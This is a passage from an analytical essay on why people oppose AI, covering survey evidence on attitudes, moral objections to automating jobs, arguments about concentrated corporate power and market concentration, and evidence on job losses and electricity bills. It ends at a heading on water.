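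Favourable opinion was highest in a group of religious and traditional countries, even though people there were not especially optimistic about science. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that people may welcome AI because they trust their institutions to govern it, or because they distrust officials and hope a machine will be less corrupt. The survey can't separate these explanations because it had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace an institution. The difference matters for predicting opposition, because a government scandal would make AI less popular in the first case and more popular in the second.

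### Whether people who use AI like it more

People with more experience of AI tend to accept it more. Eriksson and colleagues asked 589 Americans to rate, on a seven-point scale, how acceptable they found 12 uses of AI chosen at random for each person from a list of 100. Participants also rated their experience with AI from "none" to "extensive". Those with more experience found the uses more acceptable, which the researchers traced to differences in whether people saw a use as risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability.

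Experience with AI might have reassured these people, or those who disliked AI from the start might have avoided it. The study measured experience and acceptance at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

Nationally, concern about AI has not fallen as chatbot use has grown. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly. Among under-30s, use rose from 55% to 66% while concern climbed by 16 points. This age group uses chatbots the most and is also the most pessimistic about what AI will do to society.

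Hostility among young people who don't use chatbots can only partly reconcile the two findings. In February 2026, 34% of under-30s didn't use chatbots and 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society. Even if every non-user was a pessimist, the other 14 points must have come from users, so at least a fifth of young users expected AI to make society worse.

Using AI can also give people new complaints. Among people under 30, 25% told Pew that chatbots helped their creativity and 20% said chatbots hurt it. Among people aged 50 to 64, many more of whom don't use chatbots, 20% said chatbots helped and 7% said they hurt.

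Use is a poor measure of approval because people often have little choice. Search engines put AI summaries above their results, and 60% of Americans say they read these summaries. Two-fifths of employed adults under 30 use chatbots for tasks at work, where a manager may expect it. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) compared what workers wanted to automate with records of how people used the chatbot Claude in late 2024 and early 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. Some of those occupations may be small, but heavy use of AI in a job is not good evidence that the people doing it want more AI.

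An experiment could settle the matter by giving chatbots to a random half of a group of non-users and comparing the two halves' opinions some months later, but none of these studies did that.

### Objections to performance and objections on principle

Some objections to AI are performance-based, such as not wanting a machine to read X-rays because it misses tumours. These fade if the technology becomes good enough. Principle-based objections remain however well it performs. For example, someone who doesn't want a machine to hear confession would probably still object if it were more accurate.

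In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Friis and Riley tried to find out how much resistance to automating jobs comes from doubts about AI's performance and how much comes from principle. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, using quotas to match the census, and collected 23,570 ratings, or ten per person and about 25 per occupation. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, people rated each occupation twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than a human at a lower cost.

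On average, people supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with better, cheaper AI. They were more willing to accept AI that helps human workers. About 94% favoured this with current AI, and almost 96% with the improved version.

Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits, on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86 and marriage and family therapists at 5.64. File clerks scored lowest, at 2.17. About 12% of occupations, including artists, athletes and funeral directors, stayed off limits even when AI was assumed to be better and cheaper. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, suggests that in such work it matters who does the job as well as how it turns out. Mourners, for example,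 want a person present at a funeral, and a lower price would not make up for that person's absence.

Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is, but their figures support a weaker claim. With current AI, 70% of occupations lacked public support for automation. With better and cheaper AI, 42% still did, which is three-fifths of the occupations people had wanted to protect. Opposition in those occupations may have softened, but it did not disappear.

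If the 12% of occupations that were off limits are part of the 42% that still lacked support, people neither supported automating the other 30% nor found the idea repugnant. The jobs people remained ambivalent about include baker and nuclear reactor operator. Some respondents may not have believed that AI would run a reactor better than a person, even when told to imagine it. Others may have worried about unemployment, which is not a moral objection to the machine and can remain a concern even if the machine works perfectly.

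A company can expect objections to an AI tool's mistakes to fade as the tool improves, but better software won't overcome an objection in principle, such as the belief that a therapist has to be human. Friis and Riley found that the jobs people wanted to protect from automation tended to pay more and to employ disproportionately White and female workers. Letting public feeling decide which jobs to automate could therefore widen economic and racial inequality while reducing gender inequality.

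This is closer to an experiment than most of the evidence, because the researchers changed the description of AI and recorded how the same people's answers changed. But everyone considered current AI first and improved AI second, so some may have guessed that the researchers expected them to become more favourable.

The survey's questions were also hypothetical. In Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a copy of an article about the study, Riley warns that people may be less comfortable "when it actually starts happening". The survey did not ask people about automating their own occupations, and a cashier might accept automating file clerks' work but feel differently about their own. The scenario varied only quality and cost, so the results can't show how people would answer if they knew which company would own the system,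 who would keep the savings, or what would happen to the workers.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* helps a little because it asked workers about their own work. Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks they performed, even after being asked to consider losing their jobs or enjoying their work less. But wanting to automate a task doesn't mean wanting to automate the whole occupation. A bookkeeper may be delighted to hand over invoice entry but still be horrified at the thought of handing over the rest of the job.

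### AI as a moral conviction

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a series of four studies by the psychologist Michael Inzlicht and collaborators, examines objections to AI based on principle. The researchers analysed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that headlines about AI used moral language at levels comparable to those about vaccines and genetically modified food. They then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, and between 6% and 44% opposed them outright, depending on the use.

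*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* looked for three signs that opponents of AI held a moral conviction: they would still object if the benefits were large and the risks small, their objection did not depend on how much AI was used, and they thought their view should apply to everyone, everywhere. Most opponents showed all three signs. An earlier version of the paper covered four uses of AI, and for three of them, AI art, AI companions and legal AI, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits.

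These results and Friis and Riley's can both be true, because the moralization studies describe the people who oppose AI, whereas Friis and Riley describe average support across the whole sample. Even the least popular use was opposed by 44% of the sample. If most of those opponents would not change their minds, more than 22% of the sample would have a fixed objection, and the rest could still shift the average in favour of AI as it improves.

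In a statistical model, attitudes to different uses also appeared to reflect a single underlying moral attitude to AI. People who objected morally to AI art, for example, tended to object morally to other uses too. This is some of the best evidence that part of the public is hostile to AI as a whole, apart from any worries about particular uses. Opposition still varied by use, from 6% to 44%.

To see whether the attitude affected behaviour, the researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI would benefit them. People one standard deviation higher in moralization used AI 42% less. Their attitudes had been measured long before the task, so they could not have described themselves as opponents merely to justify what they had just done. But this is still a correlation, because the researchers did not try to change anyone's moral attitudes. Another trait,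 such as distrust of technology companies, might cause both the moral objection and the reluctance to use AI.

Inzlicht has made the stronger claim that moralization "makes a person ignore evidence, forgo benefits", according to the description of a talk for Heterodox Academy, an American association of academics. The studies don't show that it causes this. People who say nothing would change their mind are answering a hypothetical question, and some would probably give way if the benefits became real. To test the claim, an experiment would have to change how strongly people moralize AI and then see whether they treat evidence differently.

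People with moral objections to AI usually defended them in practical terms. They may have felt that AI was wrong and looked for reasons afterwards, but giving several reasons doesn't show that any of them is insincere. A person can think that AI art exploits illustrators and also believe, correctly or not, that it wastes electricity.

Inzlicht also stresses that people who moralize AI are a minority, despite the attention they receive. Oldemburgo de Mello, one of the psychologists behind the research, accepts in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that a moral objection that disregards consequences could be reasonable, and asks whether the objection to AI is. Psychologists can measure how firmly people hold a view, but whether this objection is reasonable is an ethical question.

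### Views of technology and distrust of companies

People who are hostile to AI often have a gloomier view of technology in general. Flanders and Nungsari trained a computer model on 287 items from the World Values Survey to predict whether a person thought AI was good or bad for humanity. The best predictor was whether the person thought science and technology made the world better, and this was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries and territories.

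Broader values were much less useful for predicting opinions of AI. Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into eleven groups by their values and social position, not their opinions of AI. The share of each group with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2%, so even the least favourable group was split almost evenly. Most of the disagreement was between people in the same group.

Zilinsky and Zeitzoff, in *AI, Social Media, and the Politics of Anti-technology*, found a similar general attitude among Americans. They built a scale from questions about social media, AI and modern life, tested it on two samples, and found that people who disliked one tended to dislike the others. People with high scores also held different views on technology policy and on contentious action against technology companies. These findings are correlational. In a separate experiment, they compared arguments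 for and against AI in pairs to find the most persuasive, but an argument's appeal to readers doesn't show that it made anyone hostile.

Believing that AI is dangerous doesn't always lead people to oppose it. *Beyond Killer Robots*, which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, found that those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The paper suggests that some people see a dangerous technology as one their own country needs. The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by readiness to use military force. These findings are correlations, and they may not apply to chatbots or data centres because they concern military uses.

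Other researchers have found that people's hopes and fears about AI are partly separate. In 2020, Schepman and Rodway introduced a scale that scores positive and negative attitudes independently, because a person can hold both strongly. According to Flanders and Nungsari, Schepman and Rodway later linked positive attitudes to general trust and negative attitudes to distrust of corporations.

The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports from Pew's February survey that 59% of Americans did not trust companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% did not trust the government to regulate it effectively. Distrust of companies could be a cause of negative attitudes toward AI or a result of them, since a bad experience with a chatbot might lower someone's opinion of the company that sells it. But if the distrust comes first, more capable models won't remove the objection,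 and may strengthen it by giving the same companies a more powerful product.

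## The argument from concentrated power

Many people who are hostile to AI also distrust the companies that make it. Several writers have developed that distrust into an argument that opposing AI is reasonable because of who controls it, even if the products work well. None of them sets out every step, but put together their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A few companies decide how to build AI and where to introduce it.
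2. Most of the people affected never consented to those decisions and can't easily opt out of the results.
3. The usual ways of controlling powerful companies, such as regulation, competition and elections, are weak in this case.
4. When people can't control a powerful project by the usual means, opposing the whole project is a reasonable way to contest it.

The conclusion is that opposing AI as a whole is reasonable, even for someone who uses a chatbot every day. None of the four steps depends on whether AI is useful, so a company can't rebut the argument by showing that its products save time.

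### Versions of the argument

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley, named the popular version of this argument "AI populism". In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), she defines it as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". In her account, AI populists think that out-of-touch billionaires are pushing AI onto an unwilling public to lay off workers and watch the population. It doesn't matter to them whether ChatGPT helps them personally or driverless cars are somewhat safer.

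Sun describes this outlook without fully endorsing it. In *my week with the AI populists*, her account of a trip to Washington in February 2026, she says she isn't interested in blanket bans on data centres or chatbots. But a morning in Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centres loom over back gardens and sports fields, helped her understand why people hate AI with such conviction.

Dan McQuillan, an academic at Goldsmiths, University of London, goes further and has called himself an "AI abolitionist". In his book *Resisting AI* (2022), he treats AI as an extension of bureaucracies that already sort people and shut some out of jobs, loans and medical care, and he warns that authoritarian governments could readily use it. His *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026) proposes "decomputing", a deliberate retreat from large-scale computing and automation that borrows from the degrowth movement.

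*Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute by Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), argues that people should ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society instead of whether ChatGPT is useful. It says nobody can fight the power of technology billionaires without rejecting the industry's current path. Its proposals include firm legal limits on the most harmful uses of AI, union organising and the break-up of large companies.

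The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson accept much of the diagnosis but not the conclusion. In *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt from their book *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that concentrated corporate power has pushed technology too far towards automation and surveillance. They think that a "handful of entrepreneurs and engineers" should not settle its direction alone. They want public pressure and government incentives to redirect it towards tools that make workers more productive and give them new tasks, which they say need not involve blocking automation. Acemoglu still calls for "pro-worker AI" in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026).

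These writers disagree about whether existing institutions can limit concentrated power. Acemoglu and Johnson rely on governments to change companies' incentives, and the AI Now Institute wants laws and antitrust cases. McQuillan, in a passage reproduced in *How can AI become a "machinery of the commons"?*, expects no help from liberal regulation and reform, and looks to workers' councils and people's assemblies instead.

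They also disagree about whether the technology itself is at fault. Acemoglu told The Wall Street Journal that there is "nothing inevitable about growing concentration in the tech sector". In *Decomputing as Resistance* (2025), the abstract of a lecture, McQuillan argues that scale is the core logic of today's data systems and that it leads to authoritarianism. The AI Now Institute falls somewhere in between. It calls AI "an inherently centralizing technology" but also describes a future in which AI supports fair wages and safer work.

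### Whether a few companies decide

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share and add the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Since 2023, American competition agencies have called a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The previous threshold was 2,500.

The scores in the table's first two rows come from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), and the rest come from *Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026).

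| Market or activity | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model services, early 2023 | 4,558 |
| Language model services, early 2026 | 2,086 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| Use of models through the platform OpenRouter | about 1,150 |
| Frontier models, by developer, 2025 | about 490 |
| Frontier models, by developer's country, 2026 (provisional) | about 5,539 |

The concentration score for language model services more than halved in three years. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* classes the market as moderately concentrated, which fits the old threshold. Under the current threshold, the market is still highly concentrated, and the four largest firms hold 81% of it.

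Some of the low scores reflect what the researchers counted. OpenRouter passes requests from software developers to many competing models, so its figures miss people who just use the ChatGPT app. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of the American public use ChatGPT, 24% use Google's Gemini and 17% use Microsoft's Copilot. No other chatbot in the survey reached 15%.

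Ownership of computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the five had equal shares, they would add only about 1,000 points to the index, so even this concentration could fall below the agencies' threshold. Owning chips is also different from deciding what runs on them. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply, though their share was growing.

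*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) shows that how concentrated the supply chain appears depends on the measure used. Among 740 organisations in computing and hardware, the best-connected tenth accounted for 85.5% of the connections, and the paper calls the supply chain highly concentrated. But the same data give a concentration index of only 540 on the usual scale, equivalent to about 18 firms of equal size. The paper counts relationships between organisations and notes that using revenue would probably give a higher figure.

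Technology companies say that competition is working. *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive* (Jones, 2026) points to falling prices and to rivals that keep overtaking market leaders, though Jones writes for a trade association with an obvious interest in that conclusion. Independent evidence supports part of the claim. Windows runs on about 70% of desktop computers, which ought to help Microsoft sell its own AI, but Microsoft's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% to 11.5%, according to figures collected in *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026).

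This may not last. Colville (2026) warns in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that a few companies could control the agents that book, shop and fill in forms for everybody else. Wheeler (2026) argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. Gahntz (2026) thinks the market's structure is still unsettled, and *Who Wins AI?* sketches four outcomes, depending on how much capital a company needs and whether models become interchangeable. Only one of them is a market that the technology giants dominate because each new model needs more money, data and computing than the last.

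Open-weight models provide another objection to the claim that a few companies make the decisions. Their developers publish the finished model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, modify it and keep using it whatever the developer does later. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that downloads of open models became much less concentrated after the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, as online groups and unaffiliated individuals began building on such models.

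Publishing a model gives power to people who can use it. A translator whose clients have switched to a free model gains little from being able to download it too. Many people can adapt an open-weight model, but the original developer still decides what to train it on and when to release it. Chinese and American organisations together released 89% of the frontier models counted for 2025, which is why the score by country is so high.

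The index is designed to help regulators judge market power, such as whether firms could raise prices. The argument from concentrated power depends on a different claim, that people outside the companies have little say. A market of twenty equal rivals would score 500, and all of them might still decide to automate the same jobs. Competition could even make it harder for any one of them to hold back.

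On that reading, a few companies do make the decisions about AI, but the same is true of cars and medicines. Acemoglu and Johnson would answer that decisions about AI reach much further, into work, surveillance and politics. If they are right, a lack of outside influence matters more in AI than in the car industry, even if the car industry is more concentrated.

### Consent and opting out

According to the AI Now Institute, AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". How well this description fits a person's situation depends on how AI affects them.

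It is fairly easy not to be a customer for AI, and about half of American adults don't use chatbots. But companies also add AI to products that people already have. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Google, which in January 2025 automatically added new AI features to its office software for business customers and raised the price. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans whether they read the AI summaries above search results, 10% weren't sure. It is hard to decline a feature if you don't know whether you are using it, although an unwanted summary is a small burden.

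Refusing to use AI can have worse consequences at work. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, but they didn't ask how many had a choice. The AI Now Institute says employers have pressed programmers to use Copilot. A programmer can refuse and look for another job, but that isn't easy.

The claim is strongest when AI is used to help judge people. Someone applying for a job or a loan may never learn that software ranked the application, and often has no way to opt out or correct mistakes. This is a good reason to demand notice and human review, but a weaker reason to oppose chatbots or medical research tools, which don't put anyone in that position.

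People who never use AI may still have helped to create it, because companies train models on text that millions of people wrote and shared. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares this with the enclosure of English common land. Villagers once had rights to graze animals, gather firewood and farm on land that a local lord owned. Between about 1600 and 1800, wealthy landowners took most of this land into exclusive private ownership, which the historian E. P. Thompson called "class robbery". Many villagers lost their livelihoods, and over time their descendants became the factory workforce.

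Williams argues that AI companies are likewise turning shared wealth into private wealth. They hope to earn trillions of dollars, while the people who wrote the training material can expect a few billion in total, mostly from a settlement of about $1.5 billion between Anthropic and authors. Nobody can ask permission from everyone who ever wrote something on the internet, the way a film producer can ask a dead novelist's estate.

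Enclosure took the field away, whereas Wikipedia is still there after a company has copied it. Williams accepts this difference and also concedes that AI gives something back, including new mathematics, and that villages sometimes agreed to enclosure in the hope of gains, which sometimes came.

Williams therefore emphasizes a different kind of loss, the damage to communities that maintain shared knowledge. Volunteers on free software projects now have to sort through large numbers of poor AI-written contributions. Wikipedia's editors had the same problem and banned nearly all contributions written with language models. The ban shows that such communities can defend themselves, but the work falls on unpaid volunteers rather than on the AI companies.

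A general objection is that nobody consented to electricity or the motor car either. If inventors needed permission from everyone they might affect, they could never release anything. But governments licensed drivers, set speed limits and held manufacturers responsible for dangerous designs. Such collective control can substitute for individual consent, so the lack of consent is a serious complaint mainly where collective control fails.

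### Whether the usual controls are weak

Most Americans lack confidence in the government to regulate AI, and most lack confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share who doubted the government rose by five points, while the share who doubted companies did not change. The Pew Research Center's results by party show large shifts in opposite directions that don't appear in the national figures.

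| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

The change of president between the two surveys probably explains much of this. Still, in both years a majority of each party lacked confidence in the government and in the companies. Those doubts help explain why people might not want to wait for regulators, but they don't prove that the controls are weak, since the public can misjudge an institution.

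Political money is more direct evidence. Sun describes Leading the Future, an industry-backed committee that spends on elections, as a "$100 million cudgel", and says that few Republicans in Congress will risk losing the industry's money or the president's support. A rival committee that favours regulation has less money. Only elections and votes in Congress, not the size of a budget, can show what effect the money has.

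*The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, an essay on Substack, argues more broadly that American institutions respond poorly to the public. It cites a 2014 study that found economic elites had substantial independent influence on American policy, while average citizens had little or none. It also quotes the columnist Michelle Goldberg, who argues that the United States lacks the institutions, such as strong unions, that help other countries share the gains from new technology.

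The legal scholar Veitch (2025) takes the claim to its extreme in *Algorithmic A-Legality*. Law sorts the conduct of persons into legal and illegal and punishes what is illegal. An AI agent that acts on its own is not a legal person and no sanction can deter it, so Veitch concludes that its actions are neither legal nor illegal. This conclusion is hard to accept because courts have long held people responsible for dogs and faulty brakes, which aren't legal persons either, and they can also hold a company responsible for an agent it releases.

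Veitch's more ordinary points are stronger. Companies can move across borders while regulators can't, enforcement is split among small agencies, and governments buy surveillance and security systems from the firms they are supposed to supervise.

Some controls are working, though. American judges have ruled that Google illegally monopolised search and parts of online advertising, and the AI Now Institute counts these rulings as major victories. But in September 2025 the judge in the search case declined to make Google sell its browser, Chrome. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are investigating the risk of monopoly in AI.

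AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Opponents of AI who fear dangerous systems might welcome a coordinated slowdown, but those who fear concentrated power have reason to dislike an agreement that lets the largest companies set the pace.

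Local government has been one of the more effective controls, as the many stalled data centre projects show. A data centre needs land, power and a permit, so a council can refuse it, but a company needs no council permit to train a model to replace call-centre staff. Sun's friends in the industry complain that blocking data centres only moves construction elsewhere. She thinks they are probably right but missing the point, because people who feel powerless grasp "whatever leverage they can get".

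### Why oppose the whole project

Even if control is weak, AI may not be the right thing to oppose. *A Seat on the Rocket Ship* summarises the journalist Brian Merchant's argument that anger at AI is mostly anger at capitalism. The students who boo AI at graduation ceremonies see it as the newest part of an economy already stacked against them. Merchant regards "AI populism" as simply populism. The Substack essay agrees, and suggests that people in China are more cheerful about AI because their living standards have risen for decades and they trust their leaders to share the gains.

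An opponent of AI can reply that a project has to be judged together with its owners. Suppose a government minister plans a dam and will personally own the electricity. A villager who objects for that reason may have nothing against dams, but still has a good reason to oppose this one. That objection should disappear if the village owned the dam instead. Similarly, someone who would still object to AI under public ownership needs a different argument, perhaps about harm or about what machines should never do.

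Several remedies would change who owns or directs AI without opposing the technology:

- **Shared ownership.** The Substack essay proposes taxes on exceptional AI profits, payments to people for their data, and part-public ownership of AI companies. ZNetwork reports that in May 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state to explore ideas of this kind. But Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026), from a group that campaigns against monopolies, calls government stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable".
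- **Competition law.** Breaking up a company reduces its power over customers and suppliers. It gives nobody outside the successor companies a vote on what they build.
- **Public AI.** Internet Policy Review's *AI as commons* calls for open-source models, with public money going directly to communities that build AI for social needs. McQuillan rejects a related policy, digital sovereignty, in which countries seek control over their own technology, because he thinks it plays into the hands of "technofascism".

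A review published by the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, says that Acemoglu and Johnson's plan for redirecting technology ignores how special interests can capture government policy. This is a fair objection to the plan, but if businesses can capture the policies meant to restrain them, the claim that the usual controls on AI companies are weak becomes more plausible.

Defenders of opposition can also say that most of these remedies don't exist yet, and that companies won't accept them without pressure. Sun cites some evidence for this, a policy paper in which OpenAI floated higher corporate taxes and a 32-hour working week and criticised the concentration of wealth in firms like itself. She takes the paper as a sign that the political mood has shifted, though a policy paper commits a company to very little. She expects the conflict to end peacefully only through a "grand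 bargain" that addresses the public's main fears and redistributes the gains, but admits that she doesn't yet know what it would contain. Qureshi, who interviewed her in June 2026, reports that she expects the anger to continue until people feel they will share in those gains.

Opposition of this kind resembles a strike, in which workers usually want better terms and go back when they get them. The argument from concentrated power is therefore a good case for opposing AI while its present owners face so little control. It is a weaker case for hostility, because a settled stance against AI as a whole would continue after the terms had changed. Justifying hostility requires something like McQuillan's claim that large-scale AI concentrates power whoever owns it. The evidence for that claim is mixed, since the market for language models has become less concentrated while ownership of computing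 power has become more so.

Another difficulty, Sun argues, is that established interest groups attach their old agendas to AI. They can use it to justify almost any policy because nobody knows how fast AI is moving or where it is heading, and the vagueness of the term "AI" makes this easier. Her examples are Senator Bernie Sanders, who cites AI as a new reason to tax billionaires and provide government health insurance for all, and the Pentagon, which cites it in seeking control over private companies.

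An old idea can still be a good response to a new problem, so each policy should be judged by what it would do about the companies' power. A tax on billionaires would reduce the fortunes that some AI executives can spend on politics. Government health insurance would help people who lose their employer's cover when they lose their jobs, but it would leave the same companies in charge of AI. The Pentagon's plan would take some control away from the companies and give it to the military, which AI populists probably don't want.

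## The argument from harm

Opponents say it is reasonable to slow or stop AI because it takes people's jobs, raises their electricity bills, drains their water, copies their work, injures some of its users and may one day escape human control. Unlike the argument from concentrated power, this argument depends on evidence of harm.

How strongly a harm supports that conclusion depends on its size and cause. A harm caused by one product, or by how one region divides electricity costs, is a good reason to change the product or the way costs are divided, but a weak reason to oppose AI as a whole.

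### Lost jobs

American payroll records show no general loss of jobs to AI, but they show a growing problem for young people in some occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model.

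Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

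The 19% mostly reflects employers hiring fewer young workers, not sacking them. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found a similar pattern in unemployment, which has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people are taking longer to find work, not because they are losing jobs faster. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than pre-pandemic growth would predict.

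There is still dispute over how much AI has contributed to this. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) points out that the job market for young workers began to worsen before ChatGPT was widely available, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. But they found that the gap shrinks when they control for the education levels of occupations, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They present their results as descriptive facts, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

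Borovičková and Macaluso's *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026) calls exposure to AI an important but not dominant reason why unemployed Americans are finding jobs more slowly. Workers less exposed to AI account for about half of the national slowdown since mid-2023.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. They compared these graduates with those of previous summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one added nearly two points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

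That result is compatible with a 19% gap. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't change, but there is one fewer young programmer. The graduate has a worse start to a career, which is a real harm but far less serious than mass unemployment.

The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks in place of a worker. Employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help the worker. The evidence therefore counts against using AI in place of workers. This use is difficult to target by law, because the same chatbot can replace a junior copywriter in one office and help a senior one in another.

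### Electricity bills

Data centres may have made electricity cheaper for most American households until recently. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that a 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity lowered its residential rates by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024 the average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by 160%, which implies a reduction of about 6%.

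This is because customers share the fixed costs of power lines and plants. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours. It has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the utility has capacity to spare, the charge can fall to 8 cents.

A simple comparison of states could mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan gave each state as an instrumental variable, meaning that it is related to the number of data centres but should have no other connection with electricity prices. Highway length predicts the number of data centres only fairly weakly, but a statistical test designed for that problem also ruled out a price increase. Two of the three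 economists work at EPRI, the power industry's research institute. The data end in 2024, and the team warns that a supply shortage could reverse the effect.

Something like that has happened in the 13 states, from Illinois to New Jersey, where PJM operates all or part of the grid. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price jumped from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27, according to *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), written for the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group. PJM's independent monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026).

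Other causes contributed. The consultancy E3 studied the auctions for 2024–25 and 2025–26 and attributed about half of the price increase to growth in demand, and the rest to changes in market rules, plant closures and other limits on supply. These auction costs make up only about a fifth of the supply portion of a household bill. PJM's total wholesale costs for 2026 stood at $56.7 billion by the monitor's August count, and data centres accounted for 9% of them, according to Howland (2026) in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far*. That is about $5 billion.

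Nationally, the evidence is mixed. E3 notes that Texas and Virginia, where demand grew most, had some of the smallest rate increases. According to Utility Dive (2026), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that average American electricity rates rose by 2.6% after inflation in 2025 and were 3% higher than in 2019. A Columbia University review, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, attributes the 2025 rise to a range of regional factors rather than growing demand alone.

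Electricity in Texas may not stay cheap. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen if developers built all 371 of the state's announced data centre projects by 2030. In the model, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in summer, or $16.40 for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a month. About two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for new transmission.

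If developers could build gas plants beside the data centres, the increase fell to 0.92 cents, though neighbours could then object to the gas plants too. The increase also depends heavily on how many projects go ahead. With three-quarters of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase was 0.76 cents instead of 1.12.

Rules about who pays can also change how much data centres raise other customers' bills. *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026) describes a proposal under which PJM would cut power first to large new customers that don't bring their own supply. PJM would also leave these customers' demand out of its auctions, so that it would no longer push up the price for everyone else. Higher bills are therefore a stronger objection to bad cost-sharing than to AI. Sherman supports residents' right to a say, but warns that blocking a nearby data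 centre won't protect their bills, because the auctions cover many states.

### Water

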